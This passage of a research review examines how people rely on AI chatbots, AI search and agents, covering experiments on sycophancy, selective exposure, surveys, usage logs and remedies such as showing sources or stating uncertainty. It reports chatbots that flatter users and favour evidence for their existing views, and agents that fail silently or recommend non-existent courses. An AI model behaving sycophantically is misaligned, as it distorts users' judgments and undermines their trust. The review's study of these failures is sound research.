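In a test with 130 people, a second search didn't weaken the link between initial and final beliefs about caffeine (the correlation was 0.73 after two searches and 0.58 after one). The sample was small, but people who repeat a slanted search have little reason to change their minds. Asking people beforehand how their views might differ if they used the opposite term helped more, cutting the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks from 1.67 points to 0.87.

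Leung and Urminsky had more success when they broadened the answer without relying on the user. They had 793 people write a query about how age affects mental abilities and put it to a chatbot. Half got the most relevant answer and half got a balanced one that covered several perspectives, both limited to about 250 words. People who read the balanced answer had a more positive view of ageing afterwards (3.98 compared with 3.40). The two groups found their answers about equally useful and relevant.

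So people did take in the additional information, and a broad answer didn't discourage them. But the researchers compared average beliefs without scoring them for accuracy, so the result doesn't show that people became better informed. Whether a broad answer improves accuracy depends on the evidence. Caffeine has both benefits and risks, whereas giving equal space to the claim that cinnamon treats diabetes would mislead people. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broader results can expose some users to misinformation and are unnecessary for someone looking up the Eiffel Tower's opening hours.

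Some AI search tools have already broadened questions on their own. The researchers found that an early AI version of Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for the pros and cons of nuclear energy. But it didn't broaden questions consistently, and the narrow search effect for caffeine also appeared in Bing.

### Opinions in conversation

People may put more of their opinions into a conversation than into a search box. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested this in *Generative Echo Chamber?* with a 2023 version of GPT-4. They asked 115 Americans to research a political question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. Participants used either a search engine, a chatbot or a chatbot that cited its sources. All three drew on the same 47 documents, which covered both sides.

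The researchers tested for selective exposure, the tendency to choose information that agrees with one's views. For each person, they took the share of queries that favoured the person's existing view and subtracted the share that went against it. The difference averaged 1 percentage point for the search engine, 15 for the plain chatbot and 16 for the chatbot with sources. Chatbot users sent about 3.5 queries each, so a difference of 15 or 16 points is about half a query per person.

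People who used the search engine could also be selective about which articles they opened. They clicked on an average of 4.5 articles that matched their views and 3.3 that didn't. The same bias may therefore show up in search engine users' clicks and in chatbot users' questions.

Neither tool shifted people's attitudes noticeably, and the essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. But when participants later read two new articles, chatbot users agreed more with the one on their own side by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for search engine users. The experiment didn't include a group that did no research, so the chatbots may have made people less open to the other side, or reading whole articles may have made search engine users more open to it.

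Sharma and colleagues then recruited 148 more people to use a chatbot that either agreed with them or opposed them. They compared these people with the chatbot users from the first experiment, whose chatbot had been neutral.

| | Chatbot agreed | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for the person's view, minus queries against it | 43% | 16% | 12% |
| Essay sentences for the person's view, minus sentences against it | 52% | 35% | 16% |
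| Change in attitude towards the person's original side, on a six-point scale | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Participants asked the agreeing chatbot many more one-sided questions. Some may have been replies to what the chatbot had just said. One participant wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please," and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. Agreeable answers can therefore prompt one-sided questions as well as result from them.

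The comparison with the neutral chatbots is weaker than it looks, because the people who used them took part in an earlier experiment and were not randomly assigned to it. The comparison between agreeing and opposing chatbots doesn't have this problem, and it shows a clear difference in the questions and essays but not in attitudes.

### First answers, order and decoys

A slanted first answer could do extra harm if people anchor on it. There is good evidence that the order of search results matters. Azzopardi, for example, describes an experiment in which rearranging the results shifted voting preferences. The evidence for AI is weaker. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton ran an experiment on predicting re-arrest and found that people did not anchor on the algorithm's estimate. A chatbot's written answer might influence people more than a single number about a defendant, but a conversation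 also gives them many chances to revise a first impression.

The decoy effect is a shift towards one option when a similar but clearly worse option appears beside it. For example, a $40 pair of headphones may look more attractive next to a $45 pair with a shorter battery life. Researchers have reported the effect among people judging search results. A chatbot that recommends three products could also produce it, but the findings on search results don't establish this. A chatbot can explain why the decoy is worse, which might help people ignore the decoy or might draw more attention to the comparison.

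### Sycophancy as the system's share

A sycophantic AI can mislead people without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes sycophancy as a bias in selecting evidence. A sycophantic adviser gives examples of how the world would look if the user were right, rather than examples of how it really is.

In one experiment, people had to discover a hidden rule. Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" but a user thinks it is "numbers that go up by two". If an AI offers 8, 10, 12 as an example, the user can't discover the mistake, because those numbers fit both rules. The example 3, 11, 40 would reveal it immediately, because it fits only the true rule. People who used an ordinary version of GPT became 5.4 points more confident on average over three rounds, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 22.7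 points in individual changes. People who saw random examples of the true rule were more likely to discover it.

United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief. The user suggests an idea, the AI affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version. The model can't show how often this happens.

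Sycophancy is common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers selected only posts where the forum had blamed the poster. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Some of this may not be flattery, because an impartial judge would also sometimes side with a poster Reddit had blamed, though probably not half the time.

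In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured how selectively a chatbot presents evidence. When people told it which way they were leaning on a decision, 62% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found a similar average, with no clear rise over time. A typical model therefore favours the user's side, but more than a third of the considerations it raises may still support the other side.

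### Approval, certainty and preference

Cheng and colleagues also studied how approval affects people. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to a 2025 preprint of the study, one version had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other had instructions to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

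People who talked to the approving version felt more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.49 points. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that the reply came from a person instead of an AI significantly changed these judgments.

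The main weakness is the lack of a neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The 1.04-point effect therefore compares two biased advisers. If they moved people equally far in opposite directions, approval alone would account for about half a point. Nobody independently judged the real conflicts either, so some people who felt more in the right may have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence of bad judgment, but only as far as Reddit's verdicts can be trusted.

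*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Participants first rated, for example, their support for gun control and how certain they were, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

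In Rathje's experiments, explicitly slanted models changed people's attitudes but standard models did not, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. Rathje's team attributes the change to one-sided facts, and attributes people's enjoyment of the conversation to validation. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments likewise predicted people's choices better than flattery did. Removing the compliments from a chatbot may therefore do little good if it still argues only for the user's side.

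Both teams found that people preferred the agreeable versions. Participants in Cheng's live conversations rated the approving AI as better and more trustworthy, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. The alternative was an AI that opposed them, so this doesn't mean that people want as much agreement as possible. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one, people found the sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. Most people seem to like some agreement, but ordinary chatbots may already provide enough.

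Some people may seek out a different view. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people chose between three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. The most popular choice, at 40%, appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. However, the researchers inferred the favoured decision from a values questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the supposedly opposite advice.

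### Selective checking

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. If so, agreeable answers will get less checking than they need. Leung and Urminsky describe a related experiment from 1979, in which people who read mixed evidence on the death penalty mostly accepted the parts that supported their existing view.

People may also be less likely to notice bias in their favour. Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In Sharma's second experiment, people noticed when the chatbot opposed them, but those whose chatbot agreed with them didn't rate it as significantly more biased than a neutral one. Cheng's participants, however, called the approving and disapproving versions objective or fair about equally often.

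People can judge a chatbot to be biased without checking its reasoning, and reading time doesn't measure checking either. In Sharma's study, chatbot users spent longer on answers that agreed with them (117 seconds, compared with 79), but they had also asked for more of those answers. A direct test would be to give people the same flawed argument with either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion and count how many find the flaw.

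It can be sensible to check unwelcome answers more. Suppose a user and an AI are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, the chance that they are right is:

(0.80 × 0.80) ÷ (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 94%

When they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right, so a check is most useful then. But this reasoning fails if the AI knows what the user thinks and tends to go along with it. If it automatically agrees half the time and judges independently otherwise, its agreement raises the user's chance of being right from 80% to only 86%. If it always agrees, the chance stays at 80%. An AI's agreement is therefore better evidence when the user asks the question before revealing their own view.

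### When an agreeable AI still corrects people

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to a mildly sycophantic AI usually drew people away from their initial leaning. The researchers gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes first. By default, the opening message told the chatbot about this leaning.

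Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. An ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The reduction was 0.13 in an analysis that allowed for the limits of tasks with only two options. Few experts expected any reduction, and 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

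A person's first leaning may be right, so moving away from it isn't always an improvement. But on tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they used the ordinary chatbot. This is probably because they had already thought of some arguments for their own side, so they learned more from the minority of arguments against it.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap between the two sides was about the same as with no chatbot. The extra agreement cancelled the benefit of the ordinary version but did not make people more extreme than they would have been alone.

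These results are compatible with those of Cheng and Rathje. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, while the others mainly compared strong agreement with strong disagreement. The kind of question probably matters too, since people have less invested in a tax calculation than in a quarrel with a friend and may know fewer of the arguments. But AI can weaken even firm beliefs. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

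Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people were more certain of their decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that the conversations were informative. But the more sycophantic chatbot increased certainty further and seemed to reduce errors less, so feeling more certain after a conversation is poor evidence of having learned from it.

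## Interviews, surveys and usage records

In experiments, researchers usually choose the questions and often the AI's answers, sometimes planting errors for people to find. Interviews, surveys and usage records give a better idea of what people think and do when they use AI in everyday life. They are worse at showing causes, and they rarely show whether the answers people accepted were right.

### How regular users think AI search works

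Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, interviewed 16 regular users of AI search and watched them think aloud while completing four tasks, one of which was to identify a mushroom. The participants came from the researchers' own contacts and were mostly designers or computer scientists, so they probably knew more about the technology than the average user.

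Even so, most of them couldn't explain how the system arrived at a particular answer. Nearly all knew that it used a language model trained on text from the internet, but 11 were unclear about how the model, the data and their question combined to produce a response. One participant first said that the system calculates which word is likely to come next, then said that it finds material in a "database" and assembles an answer from it.

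Degachi and colleagues regard these two pictures as contradictory, which seems a little harsh. The chatbots in the study searched Google before writing their answers, so each picture described part of the process. The harder problem for users is telling whether a given answer came from a search or from the model's memory.

Links to sources didn't solve this problem. Participants liked the links and often opened them, but only three took them as a sign that the chatbot had searched the web. Some had used chatbots that made up links or added sources after writing the answer, so they had good reason to be unsure what the links meant.

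Mistaken ideas about the system can also lead to misplaced trust. One participant trusted Copilot more than ChatGPT because Copilot had learned from a large collection of computer code, but that is a poor reason to trust its answers about mushrooms. Only three participants knew that a leading question makes a chatbot more likely to agree.

### Showing users how the answer was made

Each participant used four versions of the chatbot, and each version showed more of its workings than the last.

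| What the chatbot showed | Average satisfaction, out of seven |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 5.00 |
| The answer and links to sources | 4.60 |
| The same, plus the search query it had used | 3.38 |
| The same, plus a label saying whether the sources contained the answer | 4.33 |

Participants also rated the chatbot on qualities such as skill and politeness, before they started and after each task. Their ratings relative to their expectations fell when the links appeared and then stayed fairly stable. Degachi and colleagues suggest that transparency may steady people's expectations while making them more aware of the system's faults, and so less satisfied.

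The evidence for this is weak because everyone used the four versions in the same order. Expectations may have settled because people had got to know the chatbot, and satisfaction may have dropped because they were tired. The difference between the first and last versions is also small enough to be due to chance, given how much the ratings varied among 16 people.

If transparency does lower satisfaction, that isn't necessarily bad. One participant opened a link during the mushroom task, found that the page had nothing to do with mushrooms, and decided to look at all the other sources. This participant was less pleased with the chatbot but had a better idea of how far to trust it.

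People can also be dissatisfied with an answer they know is cautious. When the chatbot declined to say whether a mushroom was edible, one participant said it had done "a spectacular job in like not killing me" but hadn't completed the task.

### Mixing chat with search

Eleven of the 16 participants used search engines more often than chatbots. Many routinely combined the two, such as by looking up a chatbot's claims on the web. Some copied the search query that the chatbot displayed and ran it themselves.

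In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, Capra and Arguello observed similar routines in March 2023, when chatbots were still new to most people. They gave ten students a page with a search engine on one side and a chatbot on the other. Some students ignored the chatbot. Others used it for quick questions that came up while they were reading, such as the limitations of a measure of company performance. A third approach was to get an overview and a list of terms from the chatbot first, and then search for each term.

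Starting with the chatbot makes sense for an unfamiliar subject, but someone who then looks up every item on its list may catch one that doesn't belong and probably won't notice one that is missing. Outside the laboratory, people may not usually start with the chatbot. In the panel of web users that Iannelli and Ai followed, sessions with other browsing only before the chat outnumbered sessions with other browsing only after it.

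Yang, Urgo and colleagues (2025), in *Search+Chat*, asked 40 students to learn about diffusion and osmosis, half with a search engine alone and half with a search engine and a chatbot. Those with the chatbot engaged less with the search results. Their scores improved more on a test immediately afterwards, but this advantage was smaller a week later.

The students trusted the chatbot's information less than what they found on the web, but still used it to save time and avoid searching. Using a source without fully trusting it can be sensible when the subject is in every biology textbook and the chatbot explains it more simply. The page's design also encouraged them to use the chatbot by automatically sending it every search query.

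### Asking about symptoms

In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, people often left out symptoms that the AI needed to know. Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) offer some reasons for this in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*. They gave 15 people, aged 21 to 78, descriptions of common health problems and asked them to think aloud as they consulted a chatbot running GPT-4o.

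Nine of the 15 had trouble working out how to begin or what details to give. Five wanted to test the chatbot before telling it much, so they first asked basic questions, such as what migraines are. If the answer didn't match what they already knew, they gave no further details. This approach is cautious but tests the chatbot poorly, since almost any chatbot can define a migraine. As in the ability model that Dreyfuss and Raux describe, success on an easy question is weak evidence of success on a hard one. Four people gave no personal details and asked only general questions, so they couldn't get advice that fitted their case.

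Others worried about leaving something out. Six typed every symptom they could think of into one long message. Four, all over 65, went through the questions their doctors usually asked, such as when a symptom began and how severe it was. This is probably a good habit to carry over from doctor's visits.

Six people remembered a detail partway through, but most found that adding it late rarely changed the chatbot's explanation. Four started again, as research on conversations that go wrong recommends.

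To judge the answers, five participants compared them with familiar websites such as the Mayo Clinic's. Three asked for references, but some of the sources were too technical to help. Six checked whether the opening lines restated their question correctly. This helps catch misunderstandings, but a chatbot can restate a question correctly and still answer it wrongly.

Eight participants let the chatbot's questions steer the conversation, including one who had meant to ask about treatment but ended up discussing lifestyle. Ramesh and colleagues treat this as a risk because a person may never return to their original question. But doctors also interrupt patients with questions, often for good reason, and a patient who never mentions sleep or diet may need the prompt.

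The study didn't score what participants concluded, so it can't show which of these strategies worked. The symptoms were also fictional, and people may be more guarded about their own. On a questionnaire, participants gave themselves an average of 16 out of 19 for awareness of their own thinking. That high score seems inconsistent with the difficulties they described while using the chatbot, which is another reason not to rely on questionnaires alone.

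### Handing a task to an agent

Similar problems arise with agents, but they can be harder to notice because the user sees less of the work. In the study by Shome and colleagues, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent. Operator often froze without an error message, and some participants blamed their own computer or thought they had done something wrong. One said afterwards, "I didn't realize it was failing."

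Participants also misunderstood the agent's requests. Operator prompted people who were using it to make slides to take over its browser and sign in to Google Slides. Some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves, and one complained that Operator was "throwing the job back at me". Another participant asked for a presentation about bats and got a series of pictures with very little text, which would suit an expert but not someone who knew little about bats.

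Despite these problems, people rated the agents highly for ease of use, with averages from about 70 to 91 out of 100 depending on the agent and the task. The high ratings may be fair, since the researchers chose simple tasks and most people completed them reasonably well. But they may also reflect the novelty of watching software use a web browser, and people can't mark an agent down for errors they don't notice. One participant did notice that Manus had recommended courses that didn't exist, even though it had searched the web.

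Operator has since become part of a newer product, and current agents may freeze less often. Users will still need a way to tell whether an agent is stuck or taking a long time over a difficult task.

### Requests without a settled goal

One of Shome's participants described a gap in which the AI doesn't think to ask for something and "you don't think to tell it". Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the problem is often more basic, because users haven't yet decided what they want. They call the result a "Fantasia interaction", after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and it floods the room.

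Their argument has three main steps:

1. People often begin a task with a vague aim and make it more specific as they work.
2. They still phrase their request as a complete instruction. Thinking through a goal takes effort, some preferences are hard to put into words, and people don't always know what kinds of help the AI could give.
3. AI developers train models to follow instructions, so the model fills in the missing decisions and produces something that looks finished.

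The user may then accept a result they would have rejected after more thought. For example, someone who is burnt out may ask how to be more productive. A list of productivity tips answers the question and may feel helpful, but it doesn't address the burnout.

This differs from the incomplete requests that Wen and colleagues studied, where a clarifying question might have saved the user a step. Someone who hasn't decided what they want can't answer such a question yet. Jo and colleagues argue that even systems trained to ask questions usually treat the user as having a fixed goal to uncover.

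The main objection is that seeing a finished draft can be a good way for people to find out what they want. A person planning a holiday may not realise how much they dislike early flights until they see one in an itinerary. If a chatbot can write a new itinerary in ten seconds, rejecting three drafts may take less effort than answering a list of questions about travel preferences.

Jo and colleagues would reply that the first draft may become an anchor and stop people from considering better alternatives. Who is right therefore depends largely on how easily people move away from a first draft, and the experiments on anchoring to AI answers don't settle this. It also depends on how long another attempt takes, which is less time in a chat than with a research agent that needs 20 minutes.

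The argument is plausible for advice, writing and open-ended research, but much less so for simple facts. Someone who asks when a museum opens already knows what they want. The argument comes from a position paper whose own tests are example conversations with two systems, so the paper can't show how often people come to an AI without a settled goal. The interviews can't show this either, because someone who struggles to describe throat pain may still have a clear goal.

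### What surveys measure

Surveys can show how common AI use is, though the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of a representative sample of US adults. The table compares its results with those of two other Pew surveys, *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* and *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*.

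| What the survey asked | Sample | Answers, as a share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Do you ever use an AI chatbot? | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | 49% yes |
| Do you ever use chatbots to search for information? | Same survey | 42% yes |
| Do you ever use chatbots to get news? | Same survey | 13% yes |
| How often do you get news from chatbots? | 5,153 adults, August 2025 | 2% often, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely, 75% never |
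| Do you ever read AI summaries at the top of search results? | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | 60% yes, 30% no, 10% not sure |
| How often do you come across AI summaries in search results? | US adults, earlier Pew survey | 65% at least sometimes, 17% rarely or never, 13% not sure |

The share of people who got news from chatbots seems to have fallen from 25% to 13% in six months, if the first figure includes those who answered "rarely". It is unlikely that so many people stopped while chatbots were becoming more popular. More likely, people who had asked a chatbot about the news only once or twice could choose "rarely" in the first survey but answered "no" in the second, which offered only yes or no.

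The questions about AI summaries have a different weakness, because people can only report what they notice. At least one in ten respondents weren't sure whether they had read or come across one. Some of those who answered "no" may also have read a summary without realising that an AI wrote it.

About half of adults don't use chatbots. Of these, 45% gave distrust of the information as a major reason, which is about 23% of all adults. Some of them may be missing good answers, though they may lose little if they already have other good sources. Avoiding chatbots isn't underreliance in the strict sense, because these people never see an answer to reject.

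Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for Pew in June 2026 and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of adults used them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In the February survey, only 20% said they used chatbots to get medical advice. Growth in use could explain some of the difference, but people are also more likely to recognise their own behaviour in a list of eight reasons than in a single phrase. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a blood test may not think of that as medical advice.

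Of those who used chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, and 48% found it somewhat helpful. Bean found that people with a chatbot were worse at naming relevant conditions than people using their usual methods. These findings are compatible, because a chatbot may be very good at explaining a doctor's diagnosis and less good at helping someone reach one. Like satisfaction ratings, helpfulness ratings are weak evidence of accuracy.

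### What people say about checking

Neither of the 2026 Pew reports covers how often people check a chatbot's answers. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) provides some evidence about researchers, who have professional reasons to be careful. Fifteen researchers thought aloud as they used AI tools, and eight of them repeatedly checked names, publication years and citations by hand, often going over the same details several times.

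Checking like this can expose made-up references but not missing ones. One participant pointed out that researchers can't tell whether a tool has left something out deliberately or by accident. People may therefore put a lot of effort into checking and still miss the bias an agent introduces by not opening certain pages.

In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers who used AI said they cited papers it had suggested without reading them, even though 31 of the 75 said they often or very often came across made-up citations. In a larger group of 94 authors, 39 copied references without checking them, though some of those references probably came from reliable databases rather than an AI.

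The two groups may not differ as much as these results suggest. People tend to be more careful when someone is watching, and a think-aloud study gives them a reason to explain why they trust something. Survey respondents are more likely to hide a bad habit than to invent one, so the true share who cite papers without reading them may be higher than 13 in 75. Ordinary users also misjudge their own habits, as the browsing records in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues showed.

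### What people ask ChatGPT

Usage records don't depend on people's memory. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used software to sort conversations by topic. Nearly 80% were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, the sample contained about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts, and the share seeking information rose from 14% to 24% in a year. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that users asked for advice or information in 49% of messages and asked ChatGPT to perform a task in 40%.

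These figures show that people often use ChatGPT to look for information, but they don't measure how much is at stake. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, analyses chats that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated to researchers. It points out that "seeking information" can cover symptoms, legal questions and celebrity trivia. Accepting an answer without checking it is fine for celebrity trivia but could be dangerous for symptoms, so the growth of the category is a poor measure of the growth of overreliance.

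The results also depend on whose chats researchers can get. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that practical guidance made up 14.7% of Australian conversations, compared with 28.8% in OpenAI's global figures. The Australian chats came from WildChat, a public collection, so the gap may reflect who contributed to it more than how Australians differ from other users.

### What a click can show

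Records from research tools show more of what people do after they get an answer. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* analyses 258,935 queries to Asta's two tools from February to August 2025. Queries averaged 17 words for the tool that finds papers and 37 for the one that writes reports, compared with about five for Semantic Scholar. As people gained experience, they made more use of the citations supporting the answers.

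This is encouraging, but it may apply only to the most committed users. The paper reports that fewer than 10% of users sent ten or more queries, and people who disliked the tools presumably stopped before then. Its figures on repeat use also conflict. One passage reports that about 40% of users sent at least two queries, but another reports that twice as many people sent several queries as sent only one, which would be about 67%.

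The Asta researchers treat a click through to a paper as a sign of success, because people who click are more likely to come back. But a person might also click because they doubt the answer, and the records don't show why they clicked.

A missing click is even harder to interpret, because people can check an answer in other ways. Chapekis and colleagues found a click rate of about 1% for sources in Google's AI summaries, which shows how rarely people use those links but not how often they check answers. Most people in Yazan's experiment visited ordinary websites for at least one question, but hardly ever through the chatbot's links, so a record of clicks on those links would have missed nearly all of these visits.

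Suppose people see an AI summary in 100 searches, and only ten of the answers are important enough to check. If people check six of those ten, five with a new search and one by clicking on a cited source, the click rate is 1%. If they check only one, by clicking on a cited source, the click rate is still 1%, even though they have checked 10% of the important answers instead of 60%.

To learn from usage records whether people trust AI summaries too much, researchers would need to know which summaries were wrong and follow what people did next, including on other websites. Even then, they would miss the people who recognised an error from their own knowledge and closed the page.

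## Trials of remedies

A good remedy for overreliance makes people better at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Many remedies instead make people warier of everything the AI writes. Whether that helps depends on p, the share of the AI's answers that are right:

Change in accuracy = p × (change when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (change when the AI is wrong)

Suppose a warning leads people to reject ten more of every 100 wrong answers, but also five more of every 100 right ones. On yes/no questions, this warning improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the warning lowers accuracy by about four points. Several of the trials below used an AI that was wrong at least half the time, so general wariness looks better in them than it would in ordinary use.

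In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and feedback together improved people's ability to distinguish correct AI answers from wrong ones. But a chatbot can't pay its users, and it usually can't indicate which of its answers are wrong.

### Explanations and sources

Explanations and links to sources are meant to help people judge an AI's answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two options each, all of which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got right. A made-up AI called Theta answered half of the questions correctly, and the researchers varied whether its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

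The first two columns of figures in the table are the team's results. The last two show how people would do overall, according to the formula, if they behaved the same way and Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time.

| What Theta showed with its answer | People right when Theta was right | People right when Theta was wrong | Overall, Theta 50% right | Overall, Theta 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
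| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources without an explanation made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so sources helped people tell the two apart. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers, although the increase for right answers was not significant by itself.

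Explanations can still be worth including. Adding one to an answer with sources lowers people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when the AI is wrong and raises it by 6.5 when the AI is right, so it improves accuracy overall if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people who saw both an explanation and sources would still get about 26% of the questions wrong, mostly by rejecting right answers. That figure might not hold in practice, because people might trust a better AI more and because the questions were ones where intuition tends to mislead.

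### Why explanations make wrong answers more believable

Kim and colleagues produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore came with explanations as fluent as those for its right ones. A person's detailed explanation is some evidence that they know the subject, but a language model can produce one for almost anything. Participants seem to have judged Theta as they would a person, and 28 of them said they had disagreed with its answer when it gave no explanation.

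An explanation gives only the arguments for an answer, so a reader who doesn't know the subject has no counterarguments to weigh and may judge it by how detailed and fluent it is. An explanation can also make people less curious. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, compared with 28% if it gave one.

A model can also write a justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer, yet some people take the explanation for a record of that process. Nine of the 16 people in an earlier think-aloud study by the same team saw ChatGPT's explanations at least partly this way.

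An explanation can help when it contains something the reader can check. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People accepted 70% of those answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

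The researchers didn't assign these contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction in the explanation would also lead people to reject a right answer. An acceptance rate of 70% is still high for an answer that people could refute with simple division.

### What sources cost and when they fail

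When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people spent longer on a question with sources (1.39 minutes) than without (0.89). Most people with sources never opened a link (189 of 308). When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may also have been more careful. They still usually got the question wrong, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

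According to *Just Checking* (2025), an experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that people trust AI answers more when they come with citations, even wrong or invented ones. An AI developer who adds links without making sure that they support the answer may therefore increase overreliance.

Checking may also have uneven benefits. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, a small study, people judged a conversational agent's answers with and without search results. With the results, they wrongly rejected fewer correct answers (an average of 6.33 each instead of 8.40) but accepted more wrong ones (1.47 instead of 1.00, a difference just short of significance). The time per answer rose from 39 to 82 seconds, which is worthwhile when checking a drug dose but not film trivia.

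### Saying "I'm not sure"

Another remedy is to mark the AI answers that people should doubt. Some of the researchers who invented Theta had tested this in September 2023, in their experiment on medical questions. They gave 404 people eight yes/no questions and showed most of them answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For one group, some answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another, the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

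People got 63.9% of the questions right with the unmodified AI answers, 67.9% when the answers expressed doubt impersonally, and 72.8% when the answers expressed doubt in the first person. Only first-person doubt led to a significant improvement. The group without AI got 74.2% right, and nearly all of them had searched the web.

The researchers also compared doubtful and confident answers within each group:

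| Wording of the doubt | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First person | Fell from 92.2% to 89.2% | Rose from 43.6% to 52.0% |
| Impersonal | Fell from 94.8% to 83.1% | Rose from 32.8% to 48.0% |

By the formula, adding "I'm not sure" to an answer helps if that answer has less than about a 74% chance of being right. For the impersonal version, the threshold is about 57%. Both figures are rough because this part of the analysis was exploratory, but they imply that the phrase should help more if a model keeps it for doubtful answers. In this experiment, the AI expressed doubt often and without much connection to whether it was wrong.

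However, people who saw the system express doubt in the first person were less inclined to rely on it in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25). A company that wants people to come back therefore has a reason to leave that wording out.

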